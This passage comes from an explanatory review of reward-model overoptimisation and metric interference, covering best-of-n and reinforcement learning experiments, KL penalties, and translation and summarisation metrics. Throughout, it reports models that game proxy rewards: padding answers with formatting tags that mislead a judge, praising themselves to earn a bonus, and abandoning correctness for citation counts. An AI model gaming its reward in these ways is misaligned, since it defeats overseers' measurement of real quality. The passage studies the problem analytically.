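$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad \text{with height } \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, where the gain is 1.25. This is a KL of 6.25 and takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. With 60,000 answers, the gain is still 1.16. It would disappear at $d = 5$, which takes about 200 billion answers per prompt, so in this example extra answers are wasted long before they push the gold score below its starting value.

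Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have already changed. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at 1.79 when $d = 4.5$ (a KL of 20) and falls to zero by $d = 12.2$ (a KL of 148).

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 answers, but it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which is the only score a developer without a gold model can see.

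In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-$n$, a bounded true reward (the gold score) has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall throughout, depending on how the proxy relates to the true reward. The theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it allows steady improvement.

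### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly. Since $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a small reduction in it has a large effect on the peak. With $\alpha$ at 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

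More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left the gold score unchanged, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

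### Does a KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs, then tested it separately. At any given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores, but their gold scores were no higher. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, which stopping earlier would also have done. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

Later results are more favourable to the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small models on school maths problems. Another language model, acting as the judge, was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5, while the researchers measured real accuracy separately. A model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% accuracy. Training without a penalty reduced that to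 1.9%, and training with one raised it to 55.5%. Without regularisation, a smaller model started to fill its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags that misled the judge.

When a program checked the answers instead, the smaller model did better without the penalty (52.1%) than with it (44.2%). The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which helps when the reward is easy to exploit but otherwise mostly limits what the model can learn.

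The penalty may have benefits beyond those of early stopping. In another experiment, on general instructions, every run was stopped early based on its win rate in training, yet a model with 3 billion parameters still reached a 52.8% win rate with the penalty, compared with 44.2% without it. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

Even where the penalty helped, other methods usually did better. One variant penalises distance from a copy of the model that the researchers update during training, so the model can move further in total. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model, this raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty strength matched it. Ackermann and colleagues also tried dropping the penalty and steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward, which brought accuracy with the maths judge to 67.8%. Kwa and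 colleagues object on theoretical grounds that a KL penalty fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, and their objection applies whatever the average result in such experiments.

### How much training a set of labels supports

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the largest achievable gain in the gold score grows roughly as

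$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The reasoning builds on the Gaussian result for picking the best of $m$ candidates, whose expected lead over the average is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation. In the paper's model, answers have independent Gaussian gold scores, and any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels contain no information about the others. So for any one prompt, the data can help to choose among about $2pM$ answers at most. The KL budget imposes a limit of its own, because a budget of $K$ allows a search through roughly $e^K$ candidates. The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits:

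$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

To test the dependence on $M$, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each one to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached as the number of answers increased.

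For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks (an $R^2$ of 0.992), compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Across the proxy sizes, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve had an $R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 with clean labels, and about 0.95 to 0.96 when random errors reversed a third of the labels.

The square root is less certain than the logarithm. Plain $\log M$ reached 0.990 for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than the square root when that proxy's labels were noisy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ rises only from 6.4 to 12.6, a range so short that the two curves have nearly the same shape. The square root did fit better for the larger proxies with clean labels, but returns diminish very quickly under both curves.

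In practice, the KL budget should be near $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks fitting the proxy's errors. If $p$ is 1% and there are 2,000 comparisons, the budget is about 3, equivalent to picking the best of 54 answers. Ten times as many labels would raise the budget to 5.3 and the potential gain by a third. A developer with a small label set should therefore stop early, and collecting somewhat more labels would delay the stopping point only slightly.

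Nobody knows $p$ for a real set of prompts, so the law can't be used to calculate where to stop. It does predict that every tenfold increase in labels adds about 2.3 to the worthwhile KL budget, whatever $p$ is. That figure may not hold for reinforcement learning, which Aouad and colleagues didn't test directly. They used best-of-$n$ and an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, and Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. The new law has no threshold like the one at 2,000 comparisons in the earlier work. Perhaps stronger starting models need fewer labels to become useful proxies, but no experiment has tested this.

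### A legal model rewarded for its style

In many real tasks the goal is a correct answer, which researchers can measure without a gold model. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words. It ignored whether the answer was right, although the researchers logged that as well. Early in the run, on 84 held-out questions, they recorded the following:

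| Training step | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The accuracies correspond to 42, 37 and 28 correct answers. A drop of five could easily be chance, but a drop of fourteen is harder to explain that way. The decline was beyond doubt by the end of training, after 476 steps, when accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072.

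This is one of the cases where the true objective falls without rising first, at least from the first checkpoint on. Optimising Gao's proxies helped for a while because they had learned something about the gold model's preferences, whereas a citation count contains little information about whether a legal conclusion is correct.

The whole loss came from responses without a readable answer. The instructions told the model to finish with a line giving its answer, and the share of responses with a readable one fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among the roughly 35 responses that gave an answer, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 55.6% before training. With so few answers, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 79%, and on the smaller test set only one of five was right. These results do not clearly show that the model became worse at law.

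Sahoo and Shenk describe the behaviour as "strategic abstention", but many responses may simply have been cut off before the answer line. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and averaged 250 in the second half of training, and the reward function favoured longer responses even beyond the limit. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would do so. Of the five readings of a lower score, a change in behaviour and a formatting fault both fit, and lost ability is still possible. The experiment also used only one random seed and one set of reward weights.

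The researchers had designed a warning signal for this kind of failure, the Confidence Theater Score, which measures how lawyerly a response looks. It combined citations, jargon and length, the same features that the reward counted, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. Its average rose from 0.836 to 0.982, close to its maximum of 1. With nearly every response scoring the same, it could no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A second check, for plausible citations, was no more useful. All twelve case names that the software extracted passed, because a name needed only two parties of at least three letters each. The researchers conclude that a diagnostic has to rely on something other than what the reward counts.

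### Whether the gold model deserves trust

A gold score is the true objective only because the experimenters define it that way. One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model gave the answer "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and gave 0.55 to an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles. One riddle is little evidence about averages over many prompts, but it shows that a model can get a higher gold score by moving away from the right answer. The paper lists the gap between labels and human intentions as a source of overoptimisation that its setup leaves out.

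Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a flawed gold model's curve can still be informative, because a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. They trained a language model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a different medical test. Sonnet's grades peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's grades climbed to 72%.

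Yang and colleagues recognise that this rules out only constant biases. A judge that penalised formulaic prose would give the model lower scores as its answers became more formulaic, regardless of their medical content. Yang and colleagues found that the answers had become more like templates. They also examined which criteria the weaker judge wrongly passed, and took both findings as evidence of shortcuts in the model's answers. Neither finding independently proves that the medical advice got worse.

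Adding a known flaw to the reward avoids some of this uncertainty. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. Any gap between the reward and the ordinary score therefore came from the bonus. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478, while the ordinary score stalled or fell. In the other two runs it never did, so even a reward with a known flaw doesn't always produce overoptimisation within the length of a run.

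Their benchmark results resemble those of the opening experiment. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored lower on an instruction-following test than one trained without any bonus (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on ArenaHard (10.5 against 8.5). The two-point gain could be noise, but Wang and colleagues suggest that ArenaHard's own judge may also give higher scores for the same habits.

High agreement with human labels doesn't establish that a gold model is reliable either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained smaller judges on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which agreed with 79% of labels derived from Reddit votes on pairs of stories. The smaller judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered directly, but they were usually worse sources of reward. In seven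 of eight matched comparisons, a story-writing model reached a higher peak on the gold judge's ratings when it was trained with the judge that answered directly. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on the stories that optimisation produces, and this applies to the gold judge too. The gold judge also answered directly and came from the same model family as the smaller judges, so it may have shared quirks with those that answered directly. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

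Dubois and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. They ran the same optimisation methods with three sources of preferences: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of their training labels flipped at random. Win rates rose and then fell with the crowdworkers and the noisy pool. They didn't fall with the single GPT-4 prompt, so a developer relying on it would have kept optimising for much too long.

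GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), but it was more consistent. One GPT-4 judgement differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, with more errors to exploit. Gao's gold model was perfectly consistent and its score still peaked, so overoptimisation doesn't require inconsistent labels. But the score may well peak later with a smooth synthetic goal than with human judges.

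## Experiments that train on an automatic text-quality score

Researchers in translation and summarisation were training models on imperfect automatic scores years before chatbots had reward models. They had no gold model, but they usually reported a second automatic score, and many also paid people to read the results. In those studies, when the two scores diverged, the readers sometimes agreed with the score used for training and sometimes with the other.

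### Counting words and predicting ratings

BLEU, long the most popular score in machine translation, compares a translation with a human reference translation. It measures the share of the translation's word sequences, one to four words long, that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. ROUGE is a similar score for summaries, but it mainly measures how much of the reference's wording the summary contains. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

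Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new budget on Monday". The translation "the council rejected the new budget on Monday" matches seven of the eight words and five of the seven word pairs, although it reverses the meaning. "On Monday councillors passed the new spending plan" is correct but matches only four words and two pairs.

BLEURT and COMET replace the counting with a trained model. BLEURT is a version of BERT, an early language model, trained first to predict other automatic scores, including BLEU, and then to predict human ratings of translations from WMT, an annual translation conference and competition. COMET starts from a multilingual model and uses the source text, the translation and the reference to predict the rating a person would give. A version called COMET-QE doesn't need the reference, so it can score translations of texts that nobody has translated before.

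BLEURT and COMET are therefore models that serve as annotation sources, much like reward models trained on preferences. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two kinds of model do the same job, although researchers in each field rarely cite the other. Gehrmann tested a small 2022 relative of COMET on hard choices between two translations, using a test designed for reward models. In 86% of the English-to-Chinese choices, it picked the translation that people had rated higher, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From German to English, it did so in 59% of choices, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

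Learned scores also fail in odd ways. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced a system's English–German translations with empty lines. The real translations had scored 0.837, and the empty lines scored 0.335, where BLEU would have given zero. Replacing the system's Russian translations with its Ukrainian ones lowered the score only from 0.853 to 0.797. COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations, so it had no human ratings of them to learn from. Optimising COMET can likewise produce text unlike anything the raters saw.

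COMET's scores also depend on how generous the ratings in its training data are overall. When Zouhar and colleagues removed the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings from that data, COMET's average score for the same set of translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

### BLEURT as a reward

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained small translation models by imitation and then fine-tuned them with either BLEURT or a smoothed version of BLEU as the reward. At each step, the model produced ten candidate translations of a sentence. Let $R_+$ and $R_-$ be the rewards of the best and worst candidates, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ the scores that the translation model itself assigned to them. Training reduced

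$$\max\bigl(0,\ \alpha(R_+ - R_-) - (s_+ - s_-)\bigr),$$

which pushes the best candidate ahead of the worst by a margin proportional to the gap in reward, with $\alpha$ setting the proportion. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation data, so nothing in the procedure would have caught a fall in real quality.

| Training | German–English BLEU | German–English BLEURT | Japanese–English BLEU | Japanese–English BLEURT |
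|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.21 | 0.167 | 28.81 | 0.154 |
| BLEU as reward | 30.98 | 0.164 | 28.92 | 0.174 |
| BLEURT as reward | 28.94 | 0.195 | 20.75 | 0.202 |

For Japanese–English translation, training with BLEURT as the reward raised the BLEURT score by 31% and lowered the BLEU score by 28%. The BLEURT gain is weak evidence of better translations because the model was trained to increase that score. The BLEU score alone would suggest that the translations had become much worse.

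Shu and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare translations from different models, with 50 sentences per pair of models and three workers per sentence. The workers judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency and coverage (whether anything is missing). They could rely on the reference translation, so they did not need to know the source language. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of sentences on which the majority preferred the BLEURT-trained model, then the percentage on which it preferred the model trained only by imitation. The rest were ties.

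| Languages | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 21 / 19 | 17 / 20 | 23 / 12 |
| Japanese–English | 26 / 29 | 24 / 22 | 22 / 20 |
| Both, plus Russian–English | 24 / 22 | 21 / 21 | 23 / 17 |

On Japanese–English, the workers split almost evenly on all three questions, with no sign of a loss comparable to the collapse in BLEU. Fifty sentences are too few to rule out a moderate loss, since the true margin on adequacy could be anywhere from about 24 points against the BLEURT-trained model to 18 points in its favour.

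BLEU probably fell because the BLEURT-trained model worded its translations differently. Its Japanese–English translations differed from the earlier ones by about 12 tokens on average, in sentences of about 26 words. BLEU penalises every departure from the reference's wording, even when the meaning is the same. Of the five interpretations of a lower score, this is closest to a different labelling rule.

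The researchers also read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They were judging their own system, but the wide margin suggests that BLEU was usually the worse measure when the two scores strongly disagreed. BLEURT had faults too. In one constructed example, changing only a person's surname changed the BLEURT score considerably.

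The case for BLEURT as a reward is weaker. Its margin of 23% to 17% on coverage, over about 150 sentences, could easily be chance, though Shu and colleagues see it as a clear sign of improvement. The workers also preferred the BLEU-trained model to the imitation-only one on adequacy by 26% to 16%, a wider margin than the BLEURT-trained model's. In the direct comparison, the BLEURT-trained model was slightly ahead of the BLEU-trained one (27% to 23%). The experiment is good evidence that a large fall in BLEU needn't mean worse translations, but it doesn't establish which reward produces better ones.

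### Selecting translations by COMET-QE

A year later, another experiment with a learned score went the other way. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, used metrics to choose among a translation model's outputs. The simplest version was best-of-$n$ sampling by COMET-QE score, with up to 200 candidates for each sentence. People rated the results from 1 to 5. For two of the models, experts also marked every error, and a critical error cost ten times as much as a minor one. For English–Russian, the results were as follows (higher is better in every column):

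| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | COMET | Human rating | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 23.86 | 0.536 | 3.62 | 79.78 |
| Highest COMET-QE | 20.32 | 0.621 | 3.25 | 76.25 |
| Weighted mix of scores | 22.42 | 0.644 | 3.65 | 85.97 |
| Weighted mix, then COMET | 23.21 | 0.674 | 3.72 | 86.78 |

Selection by COMET-QE raised COMET, but the human rating dropped by more than a third of a point and the number of critical errors rose from 49 to 80. COMET also rose in the other three tests, while the human rating fell from 3.92 to 3.63 for English–French and from 4.28 to 4.19 for one English–German model, and barely changed for another (3.68 to 3.67). A developer who ignored the fall in BLEU because they considered the metric outdated would have released a worse translation model.

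The weighted mix combined four reference-free scores, including COMET-QE, with the translation model's own probability for each candidate. Fernandes and colleagues set the weights to maximise COMET on separate sentences. For English–Russian, the mix raised COMET more than COMET-QE alone had, and the experts also found the translations much better. This is plausibly because a candidate has to do reasonably well on several imperfect scores at once, so a flaw in any one of them matters less. BLEU was not a reliable guide to this improvement, since the usual method scored highest of the four on BLEU but the experts ranked it third.

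Optimising a learned score did much more harm here than in the BLEURT experiment, perhaps for two reasons. The BLEURT reward compared every candidate with a human reference, so a candidate that drifted from the meaning would tend to lose reward, whereas COMET-QE compares candidates only with the source text. The selection was also harsher here, with up to 200 candidates instead of ten. Neither study varied these factors separately, so this explanation is a guess.

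### ROUGE as a reward for summaries

The main summarisation experiments are older than today's chatbots, and one of them used a network that is tiny by current standards. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) trained this network to summarise news articles, then continued with reinforcement learning under several rewards, including ROUGE-L.

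The researchers also built a score from question answering. A program hides a name in a sentence from the article, and a second model tries to recover the name by reading only the summary. The researchers measured how much this model's answers overlapped with the correct ones and how much probability it gave to the correct answer (its confidence). A combined reward added these two numbers to ROUGE-L, with weights that were either equal or fitted to a small set of human ratings. Three English speakers then rated each model's summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10.

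| Reward | ROUGE-L | Answer overlap | Answer confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.44 | 14.91 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 13.64 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combined, equal weights | 38.33 | 16.06 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combined, fitted weights | 37.94 | 15.19 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

With ROUGE-L as the reward, summaries often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text. ROUGE-1 rose from 42.24 to 45.62 while ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30, which suggests the model was adding words likely to appear in the reference without putting them together properly. Readability fell by 70%, but the question-answering scores fell by only 5% to 9%, so they greatly understated the damage.

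The model trained on the combined reward with fitted weights did much better. All three components of the reward rose, relevance improved, and readability did not differ significantly from the starting model's. But adding scores together didn't remove the problem. The models trained with equal and with fitted weights both score 136.4 under the fitted formula, yet their readability ratings from readers differed by a full point. Scialom and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater weight of ROUGE-L in the equal version.

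The reward may not fully explain the better result. In the runs with a combined reward, half of the training objective was imitation of reference summaries, which helps keep text fluent. In the earlier work that the ROUGE run was modelled on, the best mixed setup gave imitation a weight of only 0.16%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested selecting summaries by ROUGE alone, using best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 2,048 summaries of each post. As the number of candidates grew, human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than preference for those selected by reward models trained on human comparisons.

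ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with human labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from a model trained with human feedback, which is chance level. The reward models agreed with the labellers on 62% of those summaries. People preferred the summaries from models trained with human feedback, but those models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the imitation models. As with BLEU in the Japanese–English experiment, the score that fell was the less accurate measure of quality.

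### Metric interference

Developers now use learned metrics to filter training data, supply rewards and choose between outputs. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term metric interference for evaluating a model with a metric that also helped shape its outputs, or with a related metric. Their experiments show why the usual precaution of tuning on one metric and reporting another often fails.

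The first experiment compared copies of the same small language model, each trained on 80,000 example translations from a pool of 10 million. The translations were selected either at random or by highest score on one of three learned metrics. On English–Chinese, each learned metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data selected with that metric. This interference made it hard to tell which of the three filtered models was best, but most metrics, including BLEU, scored all three above the model trained on random data.

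Choosing outputs directly by metric had a stronger effect. For each sentence, a translation model called Tower-v2 generated 20 candidates. The researchers scored each candidate as if the others were reference translations and kept the one with the highest average. The English–Chinese results included these (xCOMET is a newer relative of COMET):

| Metric used to choose | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
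|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 86.82 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |

Choosing by COMET or BLEURT lowered BLEU by four to five points and raised xCOMET. These scores alone don't show whether the translations got better. If xCOMET shares COMET's errors, its rise doesn't independently confirm an improvement. In earlier experiments, BLEU has fallen both when translations improved and when they got worse.

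To separate real improvement from interference, Pombal and colleagues compared individual sentences. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 with a 70-billion one improved the translations without using any metric. COMET and chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation, then moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When they kept the small model and chose its outputs by COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and the extra disagreements were sentences that improved by COMET but not by chrF. Even sentences with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. Choosing outputs by BLEURT also inflated COMET, but less. COMET also rose by more than human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition justified.

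Selecting outputs by a language model judge's score can also lower other quality scores. When the researchers used the judge model Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

In the 2024 competition, a version of Tower-v2 that chose its outputs by COMET came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair, but not in the human rankings. The organisers had based the automatic rankings on two learned metrics other than COMET, but this did not prevent the mismatch.

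Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings. It trains a simple statistical model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics, using only translations chosen without using any metric. When interference may have distorted a system's COMET score, the predicted score replaces it. Interference may also distort the other metrics, since they are related to COMET, but the researchers expect those distortions to be smaller and to partly cancel out.

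They tested it on pairs of systems from the 2024 competition that included the COMET-tuned Tower-v2. Their measure compares how confidently people and a metric prefer one system to another. Let $p^h$ and $p^m$ be the p-values for that preference according to people and to the metric. The pair then scores

$$1 - |p^h - p^m|.$$

If people clearly prefer system A ($p^h = 0.02$) and the metric scores system B clearly higher ($p^m = 0.97$), the pair scores 0.05. The average over all pairs was almost the same with the correction (0.8278) as with plain COMET (0.8277), but among the strongest systems it rose from 0.6775 to 0.6846 with the correction.

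One variant reached 0.8656 over all pairs by learning from every other system in the competition and using only metrics that compare translations with a reference. This gain is more useful, but it is the best of 18 combinations that the researchers tried on the same test data, so some of it is probably luck. However, xCOMET and another learned metric, MetricX, did slightly worse over all pairs than COMET, the metric that had caused the interference.

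### Automatic and human rankings in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, the competition's organisers published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They warned that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose between outputs, and said a human ranking would replace it. The human ranking followed in November, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably below the best systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall with the judges, winning 14 language pairs.

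This comparison shows that the automatic ranking was wrong at the top, but not why, because the competing systems differed in many ways at once. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the systems that followed the competition's limits on models and training data. The human references were among the top-ranked translations for only six of 15 language pairs, so a metric that treats the reference as the ideal can penalize an excellent translation for differing from a worse one.

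For 2026, the WMT organisers stopped using automatic scores to choose which systems people would judge. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced in March that people would evaluate every submission, though WMT's 2026 task page allows exceptions only for obviously bad outliers.

Simple overlap metrics are still useful. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, includes figures from the 2026 evaluation competition, where chrF scored 0.890 on the same measure of agreement with human rankings of whole systems. It had scored only 0.596 in the test of MintAdjust, where every comparison involved the COMET-tuned Tower-v2. The years, languages and systems differ, so interference may not explain the whole gap. But a metric that ranks most systems well can still fail on one tuned to a different metric.

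Some developers have switched to large language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, says that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to judge adequacy and fluency separately. Such a judge may well be more accurate today, but the Prometheus result suggests that it would lose some of this advantage if developers also used it to select training data or outputs.

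Human evaluation doesn't produce one definitive ranking either. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) ranked translation systems using several human evaluation protocols and automatic metrics, and the rankings were inconsistent. It attributes the inconsistency to compressing several qualities into one number, which always favours some qualities over others. In the BLEURT experiment, crowdworkers judged meaning, fluency and completeness separately and also gave mixed answers about which translations were better.

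## Experiments that add a second source of labels, votes or preferences

In translation and summarisation, the added source of feedback was usually a program that scored text. Developers also add labels from new annotators, conversations from a voting website, or another model's choices between pairs of answers. If a score on the older labels then falls, this may be partly because the old and new sources contradict each other, so no model can agree fully with both.

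### How far a model can agree with two sources

Suppose two sources each give one label to every item in a test, and their labels match on a share $p$ of the items. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be a model's accuracy against the first and second source's labels.

1. Where the sources agree, an answer can match both, so these items add at most $2p$ to $A_1 + A_2$.
2. Where they disagree, an answer can match at most one of them, so these items add at most $1 - p$.
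3. Therefore $A_1 + A_2 \le 2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$.

With $p = 0.9$, the two accuracies add up to at most 190%, so a model that scores 98% on one source can score at most 92% on the other. A model that scores 80% on both has a total of only 160%, so it can still improve on both. If one of its scores falls, the disagreement between the sources didn't make the drop unavoidable.

The two accuracies also can't differ by more than $1 - p$, because when the sources agree on an item, an answer is either right by both or wrong by both. Suppose again that $p = 0.9$, and that retraining on the new labels lowers accuracy on the old ones from 95% to 75%. A model that matched every new label would still score 90% on the old ones. So on at least 15% of the items, the retrained model's answer is wrong by both sets of labels, and a different labelling rule can't explain those errors.

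The limit applies only to exact matches on the same items. ArenaHard and MMLU contain different questions, so the limit doesn't prevent a model from scoring 100% on both.

### Original labels against supplied definitions

Social scientists often classify texts with a codebook, a document that defines each label. A model that chooses the right label may be applying the definition, relying on what a word like "rally" usually means, or following patterns in earlier labelled examples. These usually lead to the same answer. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by moving definitions to different labels. If the definition of a rally appears under the label "march", a model that follows the codebook has to call a rally a march.

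The experiment used three collections of political text: US news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. Each collection had ten rearranged codebooks, each of which moved every definition to a different label, and models were tested on the same 1,000 documents each time. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) mostly did not follow the moved definitions. On the protest reports, 55.8% of its answers matched the original human labels and 10.8% matched the labels that the rearranged codebook required. The figures were 20.9% and 12.9% for political violence, and 30.3% and 3.2% for party platforms.

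The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human-labelled examples from each collection and repeated the test. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Agreement with original labels | Adherence to supplied definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, protests | +10.81 | −3.92 |
| Mistral, political violence | +29.44 | −0.18 |
| Mistral, party platforms | +7.78 | −0.12 |
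| Llama, protests | +9.93 | −2.97 |
| Llama, political violence | +18.96 | +1.15 |
| Llama, party platforms | +4.63 | +1.96 |

Agreement with the original labels rose for all six fine-tuned models, both with the codebook in its normal order and under each of the ten rearrangements. Adherence to the definitions fell for both models on the protest reports and rose for Llama on party platforms. The other three changes were too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who checked only the standard score, which is agreement under the normal order, would have missed the falls in adherence.

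Given the limit, the falls on the protest reports were avoidable. Since every definition moved, the original and required labels never coincide, so $p = 0$ and the two shares can add up to at most 100%. Mistral's total on these reports was 66.6% before fine-tuning and about 73.4% afterwards. It could have matched the original labels more often just by correcting answers that had matched neither scheme. Instead, its matches with the required labels fell by a little over a third of the net gain in matches with the original ones. A plausible reason is that the training labels all followed the original scheme, so no example rewarded the model for following a definition that contradicted that scheme. The test can't confirm this, because it records only which labels the answers match.

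Mishra and colleagues also tried adding labelled examples to the prompt, without fine-tuning. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed items and false alarms. When they moved every definition but kept the examples' original labels, Mistral scored about 0.02 against the new scheme. When they relabelled the same examples to match the moved definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. So the model could use an unfamiliar scheme, at least when examples supported it.

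The model may have been copying the examples more than reading the codebook, though. On two of the collections, with everything in its normal order, adding examples improved its score considerably. A simple program that chose the most common label among the same examples achieved 74% to 93% of that improvement.

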